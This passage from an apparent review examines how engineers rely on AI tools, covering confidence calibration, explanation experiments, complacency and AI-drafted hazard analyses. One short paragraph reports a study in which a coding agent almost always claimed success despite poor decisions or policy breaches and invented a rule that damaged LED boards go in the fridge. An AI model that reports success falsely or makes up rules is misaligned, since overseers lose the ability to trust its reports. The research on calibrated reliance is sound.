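People adjusted surprisingly well to an overconfident or underconfident AI. The group with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed confidence signal was much harder to adjust to. In that group, 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

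Reversed confidence signals occur outside the laboratory. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell a writer's age, and three of them tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The task is far from engineering, but if an engineering tool behaved like this, a company that sent only low-confidence outputs to reviewers would let through the outputs more likely to be wrong.

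The experiment probably makes learning look easier than it would be at work. Li and Steyvers designed the signals so that, although their scale was distorted, someone who knew the pattern could judge the AI correctly 97% of the time. The coding models' confidence, by contrast, barely separated good patches from bad ones, and experience can't correct for that. Participants also learned the right answer within seconds. Engineers rarely do, but unlike the participants, they can check an output themselves. Even an engineer who reads the confidence figure correctly may not make a better decision with it, and testing that requires separate experiments.

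### Tasks outside the tool's competence

Confidence figures tend to be least accurate on unfamiliar work. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined models' stated confidence across repeated answers and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18 on tasks like those in the training data and 0.31 on other tasks. Extra training in stating confidence reduced these to 0.10 and 0.18, so the error on unfamiliar tasks fell only to about what it had been on familiar tasks before the extra training.

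A model may also receive no sign that anything is wrong. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that carried out business tasks by writing code. A misspelled field name produced an error message, but a poor decision or a breach of company policy usually didn't, and the agent almost always reported success. It made up a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge. Similarly, a fault tree with a wrong gate will open in the modeling program without an error.

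Measuring first helped the CAD models because the specification gave dimensions that the software could measure. No similar measurement exists for a cause that nobody has listed, such as the shared connector, and nothing would have prompted the brake tool to leave a blank.

Ordinary software could compare each new task with the capability statement and warn the engineer if, for example, the wiring diagram is missing or the brakes are hydraulic. This is worth doing because it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own limits. But the software can only check for differences that somebody has listed. If all 80 test systems had separate power supplies for their sensors and nobody wrote that down, a car with a shared supply would pass the check, and the tool could report 95% confidence for a kind of fault tree it had never been tested on.

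## Do explanations and confidence displays lead people to rely on AI correctly?

Researchers test whether explanations and confidence displays improve decisions by giving people AI advice in different forms and counting how often they accept good advice and reject bad advice. Most participants have been paid online workers judging reviews, meals or mazes, so the results apply to engineers only indirectly.

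### How researchers measure reliance

In the clearest experiments, people answer a question alone, then see the AI's answer and decide again. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, look only at the cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and calculate three figures:

- Switch rate: the share of these cases in which the person changes to the AI's answer.
- Over-reliance: among the cases where the AI is wrong, the share in which the person switches to its answer.
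- Under-reliance: among the cases where the AI is right, the share in which the person doesn't switch.

Suppose an engineer and a tool each judge whether some requirements contain a defect, and they disagree on 100 of them. The tool is right on 60 and the engineer on the other 40. After seeing the tool's answers, the engineer switches on 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40. The switch rate is 55%, over-reliance (switching when the tool is wrong) is 10/40 = 25%, and under-reliance (not switching when the tool is right) is 15/60 = 25%. The engineer ends up with 45 + 30 = 75 correct judgments on the 100 requirements.

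Now the tool adds an explanation to each answer, and the engineer switches on 54 of the 60 and 20 of the 40. Under-reliance falls to 10%, but over-reliance doubles to 50%, and the engineer makes 74 correct judgments. Researchers who measured only the switch rate would see it rise from 55% to 74% and might consider the explanations a success.

Other studies count any agreement with a wrong AI answer as over-reliance, even if the person would have given the same answer without the AI. So percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

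### The early experiments

In the best-known test, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. This was sensible because when an AI is much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it blindly also raises their scores.

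On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Researchers call this complementary performance: the person and the AI together do better than either alone. When the AI also highlighted words from the review as an explanation, accuracy was 88%, not significantly different. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall results on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them.

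The averages combined two opposite effects. When the AI explained only the answer it had chosen, people did better on the questions it got right but worse on the beer reviews and logic questions it got wrong. On book reviews, they did about 5% better even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found its mistakes there easy to spot. Everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw a confidence figure, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise to 89% came from the confidence display.

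*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs meant to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its advice and explanation immediately. Three others, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, made people request the advice, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

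When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, while people with no AI found it in 49%. Over all questions, people scored almost the same with the two kinds of design, 56% and 57%. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, people using the forcing designs must have lost most of the benefit by rejecting more of its good advice. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

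Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a case where explanations did help. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with an AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's chosen exit. Others also saw its path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

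The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in the small or medium ones. A written list of the same path's turns ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

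Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A small maze is about as easy to solve alone as by following the highlighted path, so the path saves little work. This explanation seems more useful to a designer than the view that people are lazy, because a designer can make checking easier. But errors were easier to catch in the mazes because every wrong answer came with an explanation that exposed the error, whereas the brake tool's reason for its AND gate could sound plausible without mentioning the shared connector.

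### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared a plain text explanation with five interface designs: a visual explanation, confidence levels, feedback from the user, questions from the AI, and a chart of how well the person and the AI had done so far. The task was planning meals for people with diabetes. Each design had 18 participants, who each answered 20 questions.

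Only the design showing confidence levels clearly improved accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, text explanations and the performance chart also improved it, but according to the results section, visual explanations did and the chart's effect was borderline. Even without this discrepancy, choosing an interface based on 18 people per design would be unwise.

Across all six groups, participants were initially right and the AI wrong in 203 cases, and they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of these (46%). In 481 cases, participants were initially wrong and the AI right, and they switched to the right answer in 200 of these (42%). So people were about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Their overall accuracy rose only from about 65% to 68%, while the AI alone was right about 78% of the time.

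Srinivasan and Thomason varied the explanations people received according to how much each person trusted the AI. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. Each participant answered 30 questions, learned the correct answer after each one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

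The adaptive assistant explained why its answer might be right when trust was below 5, and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model and 60 participants answering science questions, results improved at the moments of low or high trust:

| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
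| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |

Showing the same kinds of explanation all the time helped less, and constantly showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. However, in the tests of supporting explanations, people also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down.

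This method would be hard to use in an engineering tool because engineers rarely learn the right answer after each output and would soon tire of rating their trust. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's recent interactions, but their estimates were poor. It also seems questionable for a safety tool to mention the weaknesses of its answer only to users who trust it too much. If the tool has evidence that an AND gate may be wrong, every reviewer should be able to see that evidence, although the tool could show it more prominently to some.

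The most encouraging result comes from people skilled at the task. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents with explanations and confidence figures, and then gave its final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, above the 77.6% they would have reached by always picking the better of the two agents' answers.

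Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This is only a correlation, because the explanations weren't assigned at random, and agents that cited clues may also have given better answers or had easier questions. Decisions based on the agents' confidence figures were right only 52.3% of the time. The figures came from different agents, and 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another.

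The players were also influenced more by whether an explanation contained quotations than by whether it showed an understanding of the question, even though understanding was a good predictor of a correct answer. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. An engineer who asks a second AI tool to confirm a fault tree could easily make the same mistake, particularly if neither tool has the wiring diagram.

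Smaller findings from 2026 give little reason to expect more from explanations alone:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than the AI's prediction had already made them.
- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation made no difference to people's confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI.
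- In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but accepted about as much advice as before.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which is not a significant difference.

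The nurse-scheduling result is a warning to anyone who evaluates an engineering tool by asking its users whether they like the explanations.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the results are mixed because an explanation improves joint human-AI performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A path highlighted through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it to the exit. Words highlighted in a beer review show what influenced the AI's judgment of whether the review is positive, but they don't let a person verify that judgment, because a review can contain several positive phrases and still be negative overall.

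They compare such explanations to certificates in computer science. For some problems, finding a solution can take enormous work, but checking a proposed one is quick. For example, it may be very hard to color a large map with three colors so that no two neighbors share a color, but anyone can check a finished map. If the AI does the search and the person does the check, the pair can do better than either alone, even when the AI is often wrong.

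Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. In the other 24, they judged that the explanation didn't allow verification, and none of those explanations clearly produced complementary performance. The person and AI did better together in three of the 24, but they also did so without explanations.

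The theory is still plausible, but the neat pattern in the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Fok and Weld already knew how the studies had turned out when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Bansal and colleagues, who included both Fok and Weld, had earlier counted one of the five, a trivia study by Feng and Boyd-Graber, among studies with no complementary performance.

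The maze experiments support the theory but also show that an explanation has to make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. The written list of turns allowed people to verify the exit, but following it was too much work to help. In small mazes, the highlighted path made checking easy but wasn't needed. A link to the exact sentence behind a requirement probably meets this condition, but a two-page argument for a controllability rating probably doesn't.

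The trivia result also fits Fok and Weld's claim, since players can compare a cited clue with the question. The adaptive assistant is harder to fit, because a few sentences in favor of a diagnosis improved decisions when the doctor's trust was low, even though they don't let a doctor verify the diagnosis. Fok and Weld could fairly reply that their claim is about complementary performance, and that these explanations changed how much people trusted the AI instead of helping them check it. But then "only useful if verifiable" is too strong as general advice to designers.

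Fok and Weld add that, for a single decision, an explanation hardly needs to reflect how the AI reached its answer if people can check the explanation, as with the deceleration of 38.6 m/s².

Verification can also work in one direction only. A path that crosses a wall proves that the AI's explanation is wrong, but not that the maze has no exit. Similarly, engineers can use source links to confirm the boxes in a fault tree, but not to establish that the tree is complete.

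Checking a choice between designs is harder still. Suppose a tool recommends one of three brackets as the lightest that is strong enough. A strength calculation for that bracket lets the engineer confirm that it is strong enough, but to confirm that it is the lightest, the engineer also needs the weights and strengths of the other two. For three brackets, this information fits in a small table. If the tool has searched 50,000 brackets, the engineer can't check them all, and no explanation of the recommended bracket will prove that it is the lightest suitable one.

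### Where are the engineers?

Very few experiments measure how explanations affect engineers' reliance on AI in design advice, code review or choosing among many designs. The evidence on code review comes mostly from asking developers about their work.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, who reported that AI-assisted coding had increased the burden of review, partly because they had more and larger changes to read. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up, and developers worried about relying on it too much. An interviewee in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that manually reviewing AI-written code took three to four times as long as generating it. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers worried that false alarms would lower their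 trust and distract them from real issues.

These studies help explain why a reviewer might accept a draft without much checking, but they don't test whether an explanation would change that. A direct test would give engineers some good drafts and some with planted errors, provide source links to half the engineers, and count how many drafts of each kind the two groups accepted. It would need enough engineers to detect a modest difference, and their time is expensive.

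It's hard to predict how engineers would differ from online workers. Engineers know the subject, have more time and may have to sign the result. The maze study with bonuses suggests that higher stakes would make them check more. But they also have deadlines and hundreds of similar items to review, and experience didn't protect the trivia players or doctors from accepting wrong advice. The experiments are a reasonable basis for choosing which displays to test, but not for predicting how many errors an engineering team will catch.

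### What happens when the tool gets better?

As a tool improves, people tend to watch it less closely. In a 2010 review of automation research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call this complacency and find that it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They also describe automation bias, in which people use a machine's advice instead of looking for information themselves. This leads them to miss problems the machine didn't flag and to follow wrong advice. Complacency and automation bias both occur in experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them.

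Checking an accurate tool's output also finds few errors for the effort. If 10% of outputs contain an error and each check takes three minutes, an engineer who catches every error will find one per 30 minutes of checking on average. At an error rate of 2%, finding one takes two and a half hours on average. An engineer who stops checking after a week without finding anything is making the kind of trade-off that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe.

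The number of errors that get through is the number the tool makes multiplied by the share that the engineer accepts. An invented example shows how these can work against each other:

| Situation | Outputs | Errors | Errors accepted | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tool | 1,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Better tool, same care | 1,000 | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Better tool, less care | 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 16 |
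| Better tool, less care, twice the work | 2,000 | 40 | 80% | 32 |

For every 100 errors the worse tool makes, the better one makes 20. If the engineer accepts 30% of the worse tool's errors but 80% of the better tool's, the number that get through falls only from 30 to 16. The better tool is still safer for the same amount of work, because at most 20 errors would get through even if nobody checked. But if the team uses the time saved to produce twice as many outputs, 32 errors reach the product, which is more than before.

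No experiment has shown that acceptance would rise from 30% to 80%. The doctors' results are the nearest measured parallel. If a tool's errors fell from 100 to 20 while the doctors' acceptance of wrong diagnoses rose from 8% to 26%, the number of errors they accepted would fall only from eight to about five. But both rates were measured with the same kind of AI, at moments of higher and lower trust, so they don't show how acceptance differs between better and worse tools.

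An engineer can be right to accept more outputs from a better tool. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, where each decision is judged by whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, where it is judged by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time and the engineer working alone is wrong 5% of the time, deferring to the tool is a good strategy by the second standard, even in the cases where the tool fails. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard, and it is the better one for everyday work. In a safety-critical product, though, the remaining errors still matter, and besides deferring to the tool or working alone, the engineer can check the outputs where an error would do the most harm.

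The value of transparency therefore changes as tools improve. Reading each explanation regularly turns up errors when a tool is often wrong. Once the tool is nearly always right, most explanations only reassure the engineer, who gains more from knowing where the few errors are likely to be. Suppose the better tool could mark 100 of its 1,000 outputs as doubtful, perhaps because a source document was missing, and those contained 15 of the 20 errors. If the engineer checked the marked outputs carefully and found 12 of the 15, but still accepted 80% of the other five errors, three marked errors and four unmarked ones would get through, for a total of seven instead of 16. This depends on the tool marking the right outputs, so a known gap such as a missing document is probably a safer basis for the marks than the model's own confidence.

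*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues that directly compared the effects of reliability and transparency, using a simulated swarm of drones. Trust that came mainly from the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust that came from its transparency led to more correct rejections. If this holds for engineering tools, a good track record and a good display have different effects, and a company that stops funding the display because the tool has become reliable would remove something that helps people catch the remaining errors.

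### Unfamiliar tasks and new versions

A tool's overall reliability can also mislead people about a particular task. In a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better results. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

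GPT-4 is out of date, and current models could probably do that task. But the problem remains for tasks beyond their ability, because a fluent answer looks much the same whether or not the model can do the task. The consultants' tasks were also closer to engineering work than mazes are, since the consultants had to read realistic documents and write a recommendation.

Experience with a tool can help people find its limits. When the two agents disagreed, the trivia players picked the right one 27.1% of the time in early rounds and 75.0% later. An engineer might likewise learn that a tool makes most of its mistakes in timing requirements and check those most carefully, though that pattern may not hold after the supplier replaces the model.

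Suppose the tool makes 40 errors in 1,000 outputs, all of them in the 200 outputs about timing. The engineer checks those 200, catches 36 of the errors and accepts everything else, so four errors get through. A new model makes only 20 errors, but they are spread evenly, with four in the timing outputs and 16 elsewhere. If the engineer still checks only the timing outputs, all 16 get through, along with perhaps one of the other four. About four times as many errors reach the product, even though the new model makes half as many.

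When a tool's model changes, the engineer needs to know whether errors now occur on different kinds of task, and a version number doesn't provide that information. Somebody has to test the new model on the same kinds of task as the old one and report the results by category. Until then, the engineer should treat what they have learned about the old model as a guess about the new one. A better overall score may make the problem worse by giving the engineer a reason to check less.

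### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

These experiments all assume that people should aim to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this aim is too narrow for many real decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker trusts it, finds no trees for shelter, slips in the rain and injures their head. The hiker's trust was well calibrated, but "which path is shorter?" was probably the wrong question, because it might have been better to wait or turn back.

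Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people can list the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, in which they can't. Trust calibration works for small-world problems because somebody can tell whether the AI was right. In a large-world problem, there may be no correct answer to compare the AI's answer with, and the person's goals may change during the work. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI systems to help people at three levels: choosing an option, choosing how to decide, and working out what the decision is about. Accepting or rejecting a recommendation involves only the first level, and calibrating trust adds only the question of whether to delegate to the AI, which belongs to the second.

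Some researchers would reply that trust calibration only needs a more precise definition. Guo and colleagues use statistical decision theory to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. Hullman and colleagues argue that studies without such a standard can describe what people do but can't rigorously show that they decided badly. Benk and Sokol answer that these methods work only once someone has settled the options and how much each outcome matters, which is the hard part of a large-world problem.

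Both sides have a point in engineering, because the work includes both small-world and large-world problems. Calibrated trust is a good goal for small-world questions, such as whether a part has a 30 mm hole, whether a requirement has a matching test, or which safety level the standard's table gives for a set of severity, exposure and controllability ratings. But deciding which hazards to analyze is much closer to a large-world problem, because nobody has a complete list to compare with the tool's list.

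Trust calibration is still necessary despite this criticism, and Benk and Sokol don't claim otherwise. Even in a large-world problem, an engineer eventually has to accept, change or reject a draft. They also admit that their alternative, judging a decision by how well people made it, is hard to apply, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success after the head injury. Safety engineers may find this alternative less strange than most people do, because they often have to approve a hazard analysis years before anyone knows whether it missed something.

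The criticism is most useful to tool designers as a warning about the accept button. A screen that shows a finished fault tree, a confidence figure, and "accept" and "reject" buttons encourages the engineer to consider only whether the tree is correct. The engineer may also need to consider whether this is the right unwanted event to analyze, or whether a fault tree is the right method for it. The tool could show those questions before it drafts anything, when the answers are still easy to change.

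## Can an engineer notice what an AI-generated safety analysis leaves out?

A hazard analysis can fail even when every entry is correct, because it can leave hazards out. An AI tool can show the engineer a source and a reason for each hazard it lists, but it can't do this for a hazard it missed, so the engineer has nothing to check.

There is no complete list of a new product's hazards to compare the tool's list with. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper from March, adds that the right answer depends on the setting and that experts disagree. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot may be a minor event in a supervised factory cell and a critical one in the home of someone with dementia. Five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, so a difference between the AI's tree and an engineer's doesn't prove that either is missing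 something.

### What the published scores measure

Researchers have tested language models on hazard analysis since 2023, but they have mostly counted the models' correct answers rather than the hazards the models missed.

The most quoted figure, 64%, comes from *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023). The researchers asked an early version of ChatGPT 78 yes-or-no questions about a simple water heater, such as whether switching on the heating too early could make the water exceed 90°C. Fifty of the answers (64%) contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. The share of useful answers fell from five of six for the simplest heater to 25 of 44 for the most complicated. Each question named a possible cause of harm, so ChatGPT had little opportunity to overlook one.

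Their questions followed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT. Engineers list the commands that one part of a system gives another, then ask whether each could be unsafe if it is missing, is given, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long or stops too soon. They call each unsafe case an unsafe control action. Siddique cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated needed an expert's correction.

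In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) got better results from GPT-4o on an aircraft's wheel brakes. Reviewers rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios (descriptions of how harm could come about) as correct and useful. But the prompt contained example hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards, such as a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. Someone who judges scenarios one at a time can easily miss how few of them concern the system under analysis.

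In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers work through a chemical plant's diagram and consider what would happen if, for example, the flow in a pipe stopped or reversed. Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (February 2026), had four models produce HAZOP worksheets from the same diagram. The worksheets closely resembled an expert's, with F1 scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. One of the models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

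For models of 2026, the best evidence is still the car benchmark by Wu and colleagues. It supplied the malfunction in every case, so it can't show whether a model would have thought of unintended drive force by itself. The models did make a smaller kind of omission, often leaving important details of the driving situation out of their hazard descriptions. The nine models included GPT-5.5 but no Claude or GPT-6 model. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better, but none of these studies measured what share of a real system's hazards any model finds.

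### The competence shadow

Siddique is less concerned with the AI's mistakes than with the effect of its list on the person who reads it. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of an engineer's own search after seeing an AI-generated analysis. Siddique describes four causes and gives each an assumed value, which is the fraction of the engineer's ability to find further hazards that remains:

- Scope framing (0.8): the AI's categories make hazards outside them harder to think of.
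- Attention (0.3): the engineer spends about 70% of the effort checking the AI's entries, leaving 30% to search for others.
- Doubt (0.7): the engineer drops three in ten of their own findings because the AI's list doesn't include them.
- Schedule (0.6): managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the time for analysis, for example from 40 hours to 24.

The presentation *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) gives an example of how scope framing could arise. When asked for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite, ChatGPT listed malfunctions such as a faulty thermal control system. But in STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* notes that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems don't begin with a broken component. An engineer who added more malfunctions to ChatGPT's list could miss every accident in which all the parts worked as designed.

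The attention and doubt effects resemble automation bias, but Siddique's contribution is to put all four into a formula. For one engineer reviewing an AI's analysis, it is:

share of hazards found = A + (1 − A) × R × H

A is the share the AI finds, H is the share the engineer would find alone, and R is the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains. Siddique multiplies the four values to get R = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. With A = 0.65 and H = 0.85, the combined share is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68.

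Suppose a system has 100 hazards and the AI finds 65 of them. An engineer who was unaffected by the AI's list would find about 30 of the other 35, for a total of about 95. An engineer influenced by the list finds only three more, for a total of 68. The same engineer working alone would have found 85.

### Testing the model

Siddique compares this AI-first review with three other ways of working. The engineer and the AI can work independently, and a lead analyst then merges their results. The AI can be limited to support, such as formatting and cross-referencing. Or the engineer can do the analysis first and then ask the AI to look for gaps.

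Siddique assumes that in the engineer-first method, the AI loses 30% of its ability because it follows the engineer's breakdown of the system, and that the engineer accepts 70% of its correct suggestions. The result is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90, the highest of the four methods.

Staffing and schedule vary between methods in Siddique's figures. The last two columns below apply the same formulas to one engineer, first with full time and then with ability cut to 60%.

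| Way of working | Siddique's figure | One engineer, full schedule | One engineer, cut schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Independent | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| AI for support only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Engineer first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Engineer alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The 0.88 for independent work assumes three analysts, while the 0.68 for AI-first review assumes one. Three AI-first reviewers would reach 0.73. Three analysts without AI would also reach 0.88 by Siddique's formula, so the AI adds almost nothing to that result.

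The formula for independent work also deducts 12 percentage points for blind spots that everyone shares, which the other formulas don't do. One engineer plus an AI therefore scores 0.84, below the 0.85 for the engineer alone. That can't be right, because a merged list contains everything on the engineer's own list. Without the deduction the score would be 0.95, so the model doesn't justify ranking the engineer-first method above independent work.

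The engineer-first figure of 0.90 assumes a full schedule, although Siddique writes that schedule cuts affect the engineer's first pass too. If the engineer's time is cut as much as in the AI-first case, the score falls to 0.67 and the advantage disappears. The real loss is probably smaller, since people tend to find the obvious hazards early and 60% of the time should yield more than 60% of the findings. Still, a company that asks engineers to go first but gives them only an afternoon shouldn't expect much benefit.

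Siddique also calculates what share of hazards the AI must find for AI-first review to match the engineer alone. The paper gives a threshold of 0.74, but its own formula gives about 0.84. If the AI found 74% of the hazards, AI-first review would find only 76% in total, well short of the engineer's 85%. This mistake understates Siddique's case, because on these assumptions the AI has to be almost as good as the engineer.

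The values matter more than the arithmetic, and Siddique says that they are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety work. The 0.65 for the AI is also an assumption. It is close to Diemert and Weber's 64%, but that figure is the share of answers that contained something useful, not the share of hazards found.

The main warning doesn't depend on the exact values, though. With A = 0.65 and H = 0.85, AI-first review is worse than the engineer alone whenever R is below about 0.67. Three mild effects that each left 87% of the engineer's ability would lower R that far. AI-first review also still ranks below independent work, by about 15 points when both have three people.

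A tool's capability also affects whether it helps or harms, contrary to Siddique's claim that this depends "entirely on how it is used, not how capable it is". If the AI found 90% of the hazards, the same formulas would give 0.91 for AI-first review and 0.92 for the engineer-first method with a full schedule. The order of work matters most when the AI misses many hazards that the engineer would have found. Nobody has measured whether current models do this.

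### Experiments on who goes first

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyze hazards under each way of working. No such studies seem to exist yet. The closest evidence comes from code review, where researchers can plant flaws and count how many of them reviewers find.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 professional developers review small programs containing planted flaws. Some started from a review by ChatGPT, which on average identified 42% of the flaws. Their final reviews identified a median of 50%, the same as those of developers who worked without AI. Their comments also covered fewer different lines of code, 371 compared with 484, because they mostly stayed near the places ChatGPT had pointed out. They saved no time, and neither did developers who received a review listing every planted flaw, because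 they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

These results allow a rough test of Siddique's model. If developers had searched for the 58% of flaws that ChatGPT missed as well as they did without AI, they would have reached about 71%. Siddique's values for framing, attention and doubt predict 47%. The actual 50% is much closer to that prediction, though the comparison mixes an average with a median and assumes that the missed flaws were no harder to find than the rest. So the shadow may be about as strong as Siddique assumes, at least in code review. The developers lost the benefit that the AI could have given them, but they did no worse than they would have done alone.

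*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that students may identify defects less accurately with ChatGPT than without it. Thirty-four students looked for nine kinds of defect in the requirements for two simple video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. Their F1 scores were about 8% lower with ChatGPT, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and they saved no time. Students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12% in the second session, compared with 6 or 7% for those who began with it. Because every student switched conditions between sessions, the design can't cleanly separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the order. Broccia and colleagues suggest using AI only after the first inspection, which is reasonable advice for training beginners, although the evidence is thin.

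Studies of medical images and other single decisions show a drawback to having people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), people who recorded their own answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Doing so didn't make the task take longer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites research in which experts who decided first relied too little on an AI that was more accurate than they were.

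This drawback may be smaller in hazard analysis, because an engineer can add the AI's hazards to their own list, whereas a doctor who accepts the AI's diagnosis has to give up their own. But a longer list means more work, and an engineer who has just finished an analysis may not welcome 30 suggestions, particularly if as many of them are invalid as in the HAZOP study.

Engineers may also prefer AI-first review, the riskier order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, developers at WirelessCar generally preferred to get the AI's review upfront, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. If companies let each engineer choose, AI-first review will probably become the norm.

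### Disclosures that can expose an omission

A tool can't list the hazards it missed, but it can show which possibilities it examined. STPA suits this well because its questions form a grid. In an example from Raeisdanaei and colleagues, a small system with 20 commands has 80 possible unsafe control actions, four for each command. An engineer can see an empty cell immediately. It helps if the tool also fills in the cells it classifies as harmless and gives the reason, because an empty cell could otherwise mean either "safe" or "not considered".

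A full grid shows only that the tool covered every command on the list. If the engineers left a command out of the system model, the grid has no row for it, so all 80 cells can be full even when the most dangerous command is missing.

For the brake controller's fault tree, the tool could list kinds of shared cause, such as power supply, connectors, software and temperature, and state whether it had searched for each. The entry "Connectors: not searched, no wiring diagram" would direct the engineer to the part of the tree that is wrong.

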